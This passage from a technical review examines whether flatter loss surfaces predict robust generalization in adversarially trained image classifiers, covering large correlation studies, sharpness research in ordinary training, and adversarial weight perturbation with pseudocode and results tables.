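The disagreement with Stutz and colleagues is partly about what flatness should predict. Their correlation of 0.85 was with adversarial test loss, which is closer to robust test accuracy than to the generalization gap. The two studies agree on the direction of the correlation with robust test accuracy.

The choice of outcome cannot explain the whole conflict. Wu and colleagues had also compared flatness with the gap itself, and Stutz and colleagues plotted flatness against the gap in loss and found that flatter models had smaller gaps. A separate calculation from the published table for Stutz and colleagues' 19 main methods gives a Kendall correlation of 0.67 between average-case flatness and the gap in robust accuracy, whereas Kim and colleagues found −0.36.

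The mix of models explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. All 19 methods in the smaller study start from the same ResNet-18 with multi-step attacks, and the published table gives their flatness at the last epoch, when differences in overfitting are largest. The larger study includes models trained normally, models trained with one-step attacks, and models stopped early.

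Even so, the correlation does not become positive among the better-fitted models, where it is −0.15. Its sign there depends on which choice varies:

| Choice that varies | $\psi$ for average-case flatness and the gap, training loss at most 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Weight perturbation (none or AWP) | 0.14 |
| Training method | 0.12 |
| Batch size | −0.09 |
| Architecture | −0.12 |
| Early stopping | −0.22 |
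| Extra data | −0.27 |
| Attack steps | −0.48 |
| Data augmentation | −0.63 |

Stutz and colleagues mostly compared training methods and regularizers, and the correlation is at least weakly positive for training method and AWP. It is most negative for augmentation. Random crops and flips make the training set harder to memorize, so leaving them out should enlarge the gap. A network that has memorized its training images may also classify them very confidently, so its loss would look flat on those images even though its gap is large.

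This effect depends on measuring flatness on training images, as Kim and colleagues did. Stutz and colleagues mainly used test images, on which high confidence tends to make the loss look sharper. This may explain some of the difference, though their measure still correlated with test loss when they computed it on training images.

The early-stopping result is still hard to reconcile with theirs. They found that early stopping led to flatter checkpoints in every network whose robustness it improved, and early stopping normally narrows the gap. Together, these effects should make $\psi$ positive, but $\psi$ is −0.22 even without the poorly fitted models. The use of training images might explain this too, but neither study tests this.

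### Stronger predictors of the gap

Adversarial training loss is the best simple predictor of the gap, with a correlation of −0.78, so models with lower loss on attacked training images tend to have larger gaps. The probability margin on the same images (the probability of the right class minus that of the most likely wrong one) predicts the gap equally well, with a correlation of 0.79.

These correlations partly follow from the definition of the gap. No model exceeded 65% robust accuracy on test images, so a model with 100% on training images has a gap of at least 35 points, while one with 20% has a gap of at most 20. Training loss largely determines robust training accuracy, so it would predict the gap fairly well even if it contained no information about how robustness carries over to new images.

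Models with lower training loss usually have higher robust test accuracy (correlation −0.58). The highest test accuracies occur at training losses between 0.5 and 1.0, and Kim and colleagues suggest that lowering the loss below this range may do harm.

#### The input-gradient norm

The input-gradient norm is the average length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the image,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\big\|\nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x),y)\big\|_2.$$

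One measure is large when a small change to a clean image can raise the loss quickly. Models that are more sensitive in this way tend to have smaller gaps. The correlation between the measure and the gap is −0.42 over all models and −0.63 when training loss is at most 1.5. Among models with similar training losses, it is still −0.35, the strongest of any measure in the study.

Over all models, however, a larger norm goes with slightly lower robust test accuracy (correlation −0.17). Experiments that change the norm directly also link a smaller norm to higher robustness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a Swin Transformer trained on clean ImageNet images with a penalty on the L1 norm of this gradient, rather than the L2 norm, reached 92% of the robust accuracy of state-of-the-art adversarial training. A smaller norm can therefore accompany both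 higher robustness and a larger gap, as can average-case flatness.

#### Does flatness add anything to training loss?

Kim and colleagues also predicted the gap with linear regression, using adversarial training loss and one other measure at a time. They used models with a training loss of at most 1.5. With the input-gradient norm, the best fit was

$$\text{gap}\approx 57.32-23.87\,L-514.11\,G,$$

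where $L$ is the adversarial training loss, $G$ the input-gradient norm, and the gap is in percentage points. At the same gradient norm, a training loss higher by 0.1 lowers the predicted gap by 2.4 points. This formula has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true gap, compared with 0.76 in absolute value for training loss alone.

The regression on training loss and a second measure explains 91% of the variation in the gap when the second measure is the input-gradient norm, 87% when it is average-case flatness, and only 86% for several others. Adding a variable cannot worsen the fit, so training loss alone can explain at most 86%, apart from rounding. If training loss alone comes close to that limit, average-case flatness adds only about one percentage point.

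PAC-Bayes flatness did better in a test on held-out models. Kim and colleagues split the models into five parts, fitted the regression on four and tested it on the fifth. Training loss alone gave an average rank correlation of 0.72. Adding the input-gradient norm raised it to 0.77, and adding a PAC-Bayes flatness measure on PGD-10 examples raised it to 0.81. These gains are uncertain because the standard deviation across the five parts was between 0.07 and 0.13, but flatness may contain information that the other two measures lack.

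Robust test accuracy was much harder to predict. The regression on training loss and average-case flatness explained only 12% of its variation. Replacing average-case flatness with PAC-Bayes flatness on PGD-10 examples raised this to 48%, the highest for any second measure, while scale-invariant sharpness on clean images raised it to 41%. The published figures omit the signs of these effects, so they do not establish that flatter models are more accurate.

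#### Weight norms and boundary thickness

Two other measures work better under particular conditions. The path norm is the sum of a network's outputs when all its weights are squared and its input is all ones. Its correlation with the gap is 0.35 across all models and 0.63 among the better-fitted ones.

Boundary thickness is the distance over which the network's probabilities change from one class to another between a clean image and its adversarial version. Over all models, its correlation with the gap is −0.02. The correlation is strongly negative among models that use plain adversarial training, and −0.50 among all models with a low training loss. The earlier work that proposed the measure tested only plain adversarial training, so it could not show that the correlation disappears when TRADES and MART are included. Flatness measures tested on one group of models could likewise fail on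 another.

### Early stopping and training loss

Among models with a training loss of at most 1.5, those with higher estimated sharpness had clearly smaller gaps without early stopping, but almost no correlation remained with it. The published correlation, averaged over the two groups, is −0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.27, which implies roughly −0.6 without early stopping and −0.05 with it. For average-case flatness, early stopping made hardly any difference among the same models, with correlations close to −0.17 in both groups.

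The comparison at similar training losses is the study's most demanding test of the flatness hypothesis. If flatness helps robustness generalize to new images, the flatter of two models that fit the training set equally well should have the smaller robust generalization gap. None of the seven flatness results supports this. The two positive correlations are 0.05 and 0.01, and the other five lie between −0.12 and −0.25. The correlation for the PAC-Bayes measure on PGD-10 examples changes sign, from 0.59 to −0.19.

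The correlations behind these averages vary between bins, with standard deviations around 0.2, so many of the weak negative averages may not be reliably different from zero. Models with similar training loss can also differ in robust training accuracy, particularly when they are trained with methods that produce different levels of confidence, such as TRADES and plain adversarial training. The result therefore does not support a general link between flatness and the gap, but it does not show that sharpness is beneficial either.

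Studies of ordinary training use similar controls. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, for example, analyzes only models with a training loss of at most 0.01, so that differences in the gap do not simply reflect unfinished training. Kim and colleagues note that stopping every run at the same loss is difficult in adversarial training, because TRADES and MART minimize different losses from the plain method. They sorted the trained models into bins instead.

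### Models from RobustBench

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 published models from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The RobustBench models are more varied than the 1,344 ResNets because they include transformers, as well as networks trained on artificially generated images.

Training loss, probability margins and the input-gradient norm again predicted the gap on all three datasets. Kim and colleagues name no flatness measure among the consistent predictors. The path norm also predicted the gap poorly at first, with correlations of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. Comparing only models with the same architecture raised these to 0.24 and 0.55, so mixing architectures had again hidden a trend. The published models come with too little information to control for other training choices, such as early stopping.

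### Limits of the study

The 1,344 models are all ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks. Kim and colleagues say that the relationships may differ in other settings and under stronger attacks.

The researchers measured robustness with PGD-10 because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics cards. As a check, they computed the gap with both attacks for 30 RobustBench models. The two gaps were almost linearly related, with two exceptions.

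The attack matters more for comparing robust test accuracy between training methods. The benchmark published with the study's code, MAIR's *Make your AI Robust*, gives these results for ResNet-18 without AWP or extra data:

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MART | 54.73% | 47.51% |
| TRADES | 53.47% | 49.45% |
| Plain adversarial training | 52.73% | 48.67% |

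MART ranks first under PGD-10 and last under AutoAttack. Correlations between flatness and robust test accuracy could therefore change if accuracy were measured with a stronger attack, especially when the models were trained with different methods.

The mix of models matters even more, because every combination of options counts equally. Half of the adversarially trained models used one-step attacks, and half of all models used no data augmentation, although random crops and flips are standard on CIFAR-10. A correlation across this set may not hold among the models a researcher would seriously consider using. The study also fixed the initial learning rate and weight decay, both of which Stutz and colleagues varied.

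Work on generalization outside adversarial training confirms that such choices matter. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that averages over many comparisons hid serious failures, and that no measure worked in every setting. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), which tests ordinary models on corrupted images, many measures ranked models about as well as chance or worse when the learning rate varied, but were more reliable when weight decay varied. *Position* (2025) recommends checking whether a measure stays stable under small changes to training that barely affect generalization.

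### Follow-up work since 2023

There does not appear to be a replication or rebuttal on the same scale. The closest follow-up is by Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*. They accept that flatness alone correlates poorly with robust generalization and propose combining it with the size of the weights:

$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\;\mathrm{tr}(H_k)}.$$

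Here $W_k$ contains the weights of layer $k$, and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the adversarial loss with respect to those weights. The index avoids the rescaling problem of the plain Hessian trace because any rescaling of a layer that preserves the outputs changes the two factors in opposite directions.

Xu and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and found that the index followed the robust generalization gap over 200 epochs, especially during robust overfitting. The index depended mainly on the weight norm before the first learning-rate cut and on the Hessian trace afterwards. They also report large fluctuations in the index that they cannot explain.

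They then adjusted the learning rate when the index exceeded a threshold late in training. On CIFAR-10, this raised final robust accuracy from 46.35% to 52.98%, but robust accuracy at the best checkpoint rose only from 53.04% to 53.80%. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing late overfitting, which early stopping also does. The main evidence comes from tracking a quantity within single runs, where many things change together, so it does not overturn the weak correlations across 1,344 models.

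Other measures of sharpness may also do better than the four that Kim and colleagues tested. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) introduces one that correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than earlier measures did across 1,152 models, but that gap was measured on clean images rather than adversarial ones.

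## Evidence from ordinary training that sharper solutions can generalize well

Researchers first proposed the flatness hypothesis for ordinary training, and they have tested it on many more kinds of networks and data there than in adversarial training. Those tests measure the loss on unattacked inputs, so they cannot settle whether a flat adversarial loss predicts robustness. But they do show how well the hypothesis holds in ordinary training, and which other factors can create or hide a correlation between flatness and generalization.

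### Early large-scale studies

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of seven training choices with three options each. They stopped each run at a training loss of 0.01. Sharpness measures were among the best predictors of the generalization gap. A worst-case measure that scales weight changes to the size of the weights had a Kendall correlation of 0.48 with the gap, and the correlation stayed positive when any one of the seven choices varied alone.

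*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, looks for failures of generalization measures that averages can hide. The researchers compared pairs of settings that differed in one choice and trained each setting with ten random seeds. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change for at least one pair. One flatness measure based on PAC-Bayes theory worked well when network depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5.

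### Scale-invariant sharpness in modern networks

Both studies used fairly small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested larger and newer ones. To avoid the rescaling objection, they limited the change to each weight $w_j$ in proportion to its size. For a radius $r$, their main worst-case measure is

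$$S_{\max}=\max_{|\delta_j|\le r|w_j|\ \text{for every } j}L(w+\delta)-L(w).$$

The average-case version replaces the maximum with a mean over random changes of the same relative size. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed both versions on small batches of training examples and averaged the results. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, because otherwise the loss surfaces would differ.

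These measures still depend on confidence, so the researchers also computed versions with normalized logits, dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation across classes. Doubling the last layer's weights then does not change the measure.

The table gives Kendall correlations between worst-case sharpness and test error. A positive value means flatter networks tended to have lower error. The shifted test sets are ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet classes), HANS (sentence pairs on which a shortcut based on shared words fails) and CIFAR-10-C (images with common corruptions, such as noise).

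| Networks | Usual test data, normalized | Usual test data, not normalized | Shifted test data, normalized | Shifted test data, not normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.09 | −0.27 |
| 54 Vision Transformers pretrained on a larger ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.10 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| 72 CLIP networks (pretrained on images and captions) | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.39 | −0.51 |
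| 50 BERT language models | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 | −0.23 | −0.63 |

Most correlations are near zero or negative. The CLIP networks show the clearest difference between the two kinds of test data. Their sharpness barely predicted their error on ordinary ImageNet images, but flatter networks did worse on shifted images. In another comparison, networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet dataset generalized better than those trained only on the smaller one, yet had much higher worst-case sharpness.

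Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that none of these settings supports a strong correlation, or even the weaker claim that the flattest networks generalize well, but their tables contain a partial exception. For the 56 transformers trained on ImageNet, average-case sharpness with normalized logits had a correlation of 0.46 with error on the usual test set, and between 0.31 and 0.44 on five other test sets. Without normalization, the correlation on the usual test set was −0.55. Flatness therefore looked helpful or harmful depending on how confidence was handled in the measure. For the transformers pretrained on more data, the normalized measure had a correlation of −0.11, so normalization does not make the measure generally reliable.

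### Correlations within groups of similar networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only the models that misclassified at most 1% of the training images. This selection makes worst-case sharpness depend more on curvature and less on the slope of the loss.

They then divided the networks into four groups by whether training used strong data augmentation and whether it used mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Within each group of ResNets, many sharpness measures correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was weak or negative because differences in sharpness between groups did not match differences in test error. The transformers showed no consistent correlation even within groups, except that several measures predicted test error among those trained with augmentation.

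The learning rate explains much of this pattern. In these experiments, a higher learning rate usually led to lower scale-invariant sharpness, especially within a group. When a ResNet trains from scratch, a higher learning rate also tends to improve generalization, so flatter networks do better. During fine-tuning of a pretrained CLIP network, however, a high learning rate causes larger changes to the features that help the network handle shifted images, so lower sharpness accompanies worse performance.

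#### Different data favour different measures

Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a simple model to argue that no sharpness measure can suit all data. It predicts $\sum_j u_jv_jx_j$, so its weights $u_j$ and $v_j$ matter only through the coefficients $\beta_j=u_jv_j$. At a minimum, under simplifying assumptions about the data, two scale-invariant measures reduce to

$$\text{average-case: }\sum_j|\beta_j|,\qquad \text{worst-case: }\max_j|\beta_j|.$$

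Suppose one solution has coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1, 1). The first has lower average-case sharpness (2 versus 4), and the second has lower worst-case sharpness (1 versus 2). Average-case sharpness predicts test loss better when most of the true coefficients are zero, and worst-case sharpness does when all of them matter. Even the better measure had a correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss across 200 trained models of this kind.

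### Regularized networks with sharper minima

Confident predictions can make the loss look flat, so well-regularized networks may well look sharper. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argued that under cross-entropy, solutions with low loss and large weights should have small Hessians. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller, so it should give sharper solutions even when it improves generalization. With a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, Granziol found that adaptive optimizers combined with weight averaging generalized better than SGD but reached solutions 30 times as sharp.

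Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (first posted October 2025) ran a more controlled test of weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. They trained ResNets, VGGs and Vision Transformers with ten random seeds per setting. For each seed, all training methods started from the same weights and used the training images in the same order.

They measured robustness as average accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as noise, JPEG compression and changed contrast, at five levels of severity. They did not test adversarial attacks. They also measured calibration error, the difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The Fisher–Rao norm combines the weights with the gradient of the loss. Higher values of both this norm and relative flatness mean a sharper solution.

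| Training | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 28.1 | 58.6% | 0.186 | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 58.6% | 0.174 | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 66.3% | 0.108 | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 67.1% | 0.096 | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 68.8% | 0.077 | 2,903 | 3.94 |
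| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 71.4% | 0.014 | 4,971 | 5.57 |

The sharpest network did best on every outcome, while the flattest had the lowest test accuracy and the worst calibration. SAM, a method designed to find flat minima, made the solution sharper on both measures. Weight decay alone is a much weaker example because it improved only calibration. On CIFAR-100, it made the solution sharper but lowered test accuracy from 53.0% to 52.1%.

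The pattern has other exceptions. On Tiny ImageNet, SAM alone raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43. Augmentation narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 49.6 to 20.0 points, mainly because the network fit its training images less closely, and raised test accuracy by only half a point.

Changing SAM's radius on CIFAR-10 also gave mixed results. With a radius of 0.0025, SAM produced a flatter network than the baseline, with slightly higher test accuracy (73.3%). At 0.25, the network was far sharper and its accuracy rose to 83.5%. At 0.5, the Fisher–Rao norm was highest and accuracy fell to 62.9%. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams conclude that no particular level of sharpness is best for all tasks and architectures.

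### Sharpness as a property of the learned function

One explanation is that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn. If two classes lie close together, the decision boundary has to fit in the narrow gap between them. Small weight changes can then push the boundary across some of the examples, even if the network classified every new example correctly before the change.

A classifier with one input shows how this works. It predicts class B when $wx>b$ and class A otherwise. Class A lies at $x=1$ and class B at $x=1.5$, with the boundary $b/w$ halfway between them at 1.25. The weight $w$ can grow by up to 25% before the boundary reaches class A. If class B lies at $x=1.1$ instead, with the boundary at 1.05, $w$ can grow by only 5%. Neither classifier makes mistakes, but the second is more sensitive to changes in $w$.

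Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams tested this idea on two classes of points arranged in concentric circles. They trained 100 small networks at each of several distances between the circles. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, but both measures of sharpness rose as the circles moved closer together. Giving some points random labels, which forced the networks to memorize irregular boundaries, raised sharpness much further.

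The circles show that a sharp solution need not be a memorized one. But nobody measured the boundaries of the CIFAR-10 networks, so the circles can't establish that tighter boundaries explain those results. The explanation is also hard to refute without an independent measure of how complex a learned function is, because a sharp network can be said to have learned useful structure if it generalizes well and to have memorized its data if it generalizes badly. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams acknowledge that they lack a formal definition of complexity and that the causal relationship remains unresolved.

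### The case for like-for-like comparisons

Defenders of the flatness hypothesis can reply that many of these comparisons are unfair. Flatness may still predict generalization among networks with the same architecture, data and training loss, even if it fails when these differ. The results of Jiang and colleagues and the correlations within groups of ResNets support this. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found a strong correlation between flatness and a small generalization gap among networks trained without regularization, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

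Their main comparison does not hold the training loss fixed. The CIFAR-10 baseline classified all its training images correctly, with a loss of about 0.0001, while the network trained with augmentation and SAM misclassified about 2.3% of them. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because the correct class gets a probability of at most one half. The second network's average loss was therefore at least 0.016, about 160 times the baseline's. The baseline could look flat just because it gave the correct class a probability close to 1 on nearly every image.

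In another experiment, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% random labels, and all the networks reached a training loss of about 0.0001. More random labels gave sharper solutions, so sharpness did accompany worse generalization here. However, they measured sharpness using the original labels, which inflates the Fisher–Rao norm when a network has confidently learned different ones. That norm rose from 0.03 to 283, while relative flatness, which does not depend on the labels under cross-entropy, rose only from 34 to 47.

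The hypothesis might also hold under better measures of flatness. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness after removing all smooth changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same, and derives a theoretical link between this measure and generalization. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* argues that training supports the flat-minima account, since mini-batch noise usually leads to flatter solutions than full-batch training at the same learning rate. But *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) shows, in a solvable model of a deep linear network, that SGD need not select the flattest solution, because reducing the fluctuations in training and reducing sharpness coincide only under special conditions.

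The BERT models are difficult to reconcile with this defence. They had the same architecture, training data and settings, and differed only in the random seeds that set the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Their error on sentences with misleading word overlap still ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not identify the better models, and one average-case measure of it had a correlation of −0.58 with error, meaning that flatter models tended to do worse. The Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 also challenge the defence because flatness did not consistently predict test error, even within groups of well-fitted networks.

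Flatness is also less useful as a predictor if it works only when the architecture, data and regularization stay fixed, because it then cannot help choose between different architectures, datasets or regularization methods. Even with these fixed, a correlation between flatness and generalization may come from the learning rate, which can affect both separately.

### What carries over to adversarially trained networks

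The specific correlations do not carry over to adversarial robustness, because none of these studies measured the adversarial loss, and shifted or corrupted images are not worst-case attacks. Improving one kind of robustness can even reduce the other. In Yoo and Yoon's experiments, augmentation made networks more robust to blur and noise but slightly raised their error under L-infinity attacks.

Adversarially trained networks also tend to fit their training data less closely. Wu and colleagues' network reached 84% robust accuracy on its training images, so it would not meet a 1% limit on training error. Near-certain correct predictions should therefore flatten its average adversarial loss less, and the slope of that loss may matter more.

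Weight decay made solutions sharper in Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams's experiments with ordinary training, but increasing it made the adversarial loss flatter in Stutz and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training. The images used to measure flatness may explain part of this difference. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams used training images, while Stutz and colleagues mainly used test images, where weight decay can reduce the effect of confident mistakes.

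The main sources of confusion in ordinary training also apply to adversarial training. Combining different kinds of networks can hide or reverse a correlation, as it did among the 1,344 models of Kim and colleagues. In that study, average-case flatness was most misleading when only data augmentation varied, which matches the finding in ordinary training that augmented networks were sharper but generalized better. The effect of normalizing logits is another reason for caution, because the average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues does not correct for confidence in this way.

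The account based on decision boundaries also applies to adversarial training. In the single-input example with classes at 1 and 1.5, suppose an attacker can move each input by 0.2. To withstand every attack, the boundary must stay between 1.2 and 1.3. If it starts at 1.25, $w$ can grow by only about 4% before an attack succeeds, compared with 25% before an ordinary mistake. Stronger attacks can thus make the adversarial loss more sensitive to the weights even when the model still classifies every attacked input correctly, much as they add curvature in logistic regression.

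## Adversarial weight perturbation

Correlations across trained networks cannot show whether flatness makes robustness carry over to new images. A more direct test is to flatten the adversarial loss on purpose and see whether robustness improves. The best-known method is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. AWP makes networks more robust on test images, but it also makes them fit their training images less closely, so flatness may not be the reason for the gain.

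### The training procedure

AWP adds an attack on the weights to the usual attack on the images. Wu and colleagues start from the sum of the adversarial loss $\rho(w)$ and its rise $\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)$ under a weight change $v$. The sum is simply $\rho(w+v)$, and AWP minimizes it for the worst permitted $v$:

$$\min_w\ \max_{v}\ \rho(w+v),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l.$$

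The constant $\gamma$ is usually 0.005 or 0.01, so each layer's weights change by at most 0.5% or 1% of their norm.

In its default form, one training step looks like this:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    x_adv = result of a PGD-10 attack on x, using weights w
    g     = gradient of the batch loss on x_adv, at weights w
    for each layer l:
        v[l] = γ · ‖w[l]‖ · g[l] / ‖g[l]‖
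    h     = gradient of the batch loss on x_adv, at weights w + v
    w     = w − learning_rate · h
```

The last line updates the original weights. The algorithm moves to a nearby point where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and takes a descent step using that gradient.

The method divides $g$ by its length, so the perturbation keeps its full size even when the gradient is small. It therefore pushes the network away from its current fit before every update, even if the network has almost fitted the batch.

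For a small $\gamma$, a first-order expansion shows what the detour adds. If $L$ is the loss on the fixed images `x_adv` and the norms $\|w_l\|$ count as constants, then

$$\nabla L(w+v)\approx\nabla\Big[L(w)+\gamma\sum_l\|w_l\|\,\|\nabla_{w_l}L(w)\|\Big].$$

Under this approximation, AWP penalizes the slope of each batch's loss. This slope does not vanish when training settles, because the gradients of different batches cancel only when averaged together.

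The default version attacks the images only once, against the unperturbed network, and reuses the resulting adversarial examples at $w+v$. Wu and colleagues rejected this shortcut when plotting the loss, because reused examples underestimate the loss of a changed network. The method can also run more rounds, each of which attacks the images again on the perturbed network and then recomputes $v$. One extra round nearly doubles the computation in a training step, and they found that it improved robustness only slightly.

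Ordinary adversarial training with PGD-10 computes ten gradients for the attack and one for the weights. AWP's default setting adds one more. That is 9% more gradient computations, close to the 8% increase in training time that Wu and colleagues report.

### One update on a two-weight model

Feng and Paudice used a two-weight model to study sharpness. With its weights renamed $p$ and $q$, the model predicts $q(p+z)$, where the correct output is 0 and the attacker may choose any $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1. For small errors, the loss is half the squared prediction, so its curvature in the direction of $p$ is $q^2$. A smaller $q$ means a flatter loss in that direction.

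Let $p=0.1$ and $q=2$. The worst input is $z=0.1$, which gives a prediction of 0.4. The gradient is 0.8 for $p$ and 0.08 for $q$, so an ordinary update mostly changes $p$. In this example, AWP treats both weights as one layer and uses $\gamma=0.05$, ten times the usual value, to make the effect visible. The weights have norm 2.0025, so the perturbation has length about 0.1. It points almost entirely along $p$.

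| | Ordinary update | AWP update |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $(p,q)$ at which the gradient is computed | (0.1000, 2.0000) | (0.1996, 2.0100) |
| Adversarial loss there | 0.080 | 0.181 |
| Gradient | (0.800, 0.080) | (1.210, 0.180) |
| New weights, learning rate 0.05 | (0.0600, 1.9960) | (0.0395, 1.9910) |

The weight perturbation makes the gradient for $p$ about 1.5 times as large and the gradient for $q$ about 2.3 times as large. Both updates reduce the error, but AWP lowers the curvature $q^2$ by 0.036, while the ordinary update lowers it by 0.016.

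### The same step in sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), published later in 2020, uses the same inner step on ordinary training. Deleting the PGD line from the pseudocode and using clean images throughout gives SAM, apart from the size of the perturbation. In its standard form SAM limits the length of $v$ for the whole network to a fixed number $r$,

$$v=r\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},$$

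while AWP sets a separate limit for each layer in proportion to its weights. Rescaling two layers in opposite directions, so that the outputs stay the same, therefore changes what SAM permits but not what AWP permits.

SAM roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training because it needs two gradients per step instead of one. AWP also adds one gradient per step, but the relative increase is smaller because attacking the images already requires a lot of computation.

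SAM flattens the ordinary loss in weight space and brings only modest robustness by itself. AWP is the more relevant test of whether flatness helps robustness generalize, because it flattens the adversarial loss during adversarial training.

### Gains in robustness

Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with and without AWP on three datasets. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under a 20-step PGD attack, averaged over five runs. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, and "last" is the final checkpoint. The perturbation limits are 8/255 for L-infinity attacks and 128/255 for L2 attacks.

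| Dataset and attack | Best, standard | Best, AWP | Last, standard | Last, AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 52.79 | 55.39 | 44.44 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 69.15 | 72.69 | 65.93 | 72.08 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 27.22 | 30.71 | 20.82 | 30.28 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 41.33 | 45.60 | 35.27 | 44.66 |
| SVHN, L-infinity | 53.36 | 59.12 | 44.49 | 55.87 |
| SVHN, L2 | 66.87 | 72.57 | 65.03 | 67.73 |

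AWP improved robustness in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity attacks, it gained 10.3 points at the last checkpoint but only 2.6 at the best one. About three quarters of the gain at the last checkpoint therefore came from avoiding the decline after the best checkpoint, which early stopping also avoids.

AWP does not always prevent that decline. On SVHN with L2 attacks, the AWP network lost 4.8 points after its best checkpoint, while the standard network lost only 1.8. Stutz and colleagues also observed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 when the weight perturbation was too small, and they thought early stopping was still necessary.

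AWP's effect on clean accuracy depends on the attack and the dataset. With L-infinity attacks, AWP lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy on unattacked images from 85.6% to 82.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.3% to 54.2% on CIFAR-100, but raised it on SVHN. With L2 attacks, AWP raised clean accuracy on all three datasets.

Wu and colleagues then added AWP to five training methods on larger wide residual networks. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent at the best checkpoint. Pre-training starts from a network already trained on other images, and RST uses 500,000 extra unlabeled images.

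| Training method | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.60 | 54.04 | 86.07 | 85.57 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 84.65 | 85.36 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | 84.17 | 84.43 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 57.39 | 87.89 | 88.33 |
| RST | 59.53 | 60.05 | 89.69 | 88.25 |

At the time, TRADES with AWP ranked first on AutoAttack's leaderboard among methods without extra data, and RST with AWP ranked first among methods that used it. AWP improved TRADES and MART by about 3 points but RST by only half a point, possibly because RST's extra images already reduce robust overfitting.

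### Perturbation size, number of steps and direction

The perturbation size $\gamma$ matters most. In Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy improved clearly for $\gamma$ between about 0.001 and 0.01. The exact optimum is uncertain because the paper attributes the same 55.39% result to $\gamma=0.01$ in one place and $\gamma=0.005$ in another. The plotted loss became steadily flatter and the robust generalization gap steadily smaller as $\gamma$ grew to 0.02, the largest value plotted, but at that value robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

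Using 5 or 10 gradient steps instead of 1 to find a more harmful weight perturbation $v$ gave almost the same robustness. Measuring the size of $v$ with the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm also made little difference.

The direction of the perturbation matters a great deal. Random weight perturbations barely improve robustness at moderate sizes and reduce it at large ones, even though they can flatten the loss if they are large enough. Training with random perturbations as large as the weights themselves produced a network whose loss looked about as flat as that of a network trained using AWP with $\gamma=0.005$, a perturbation 200 times smaller. But on test images, the randomly perturbed network was less robust than one trained without any perturbation, while the AWP network was more robust. Wu and colleagues explain that random perturbations of that size make the network hard to train, so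 its robustness on the training images collapses too.

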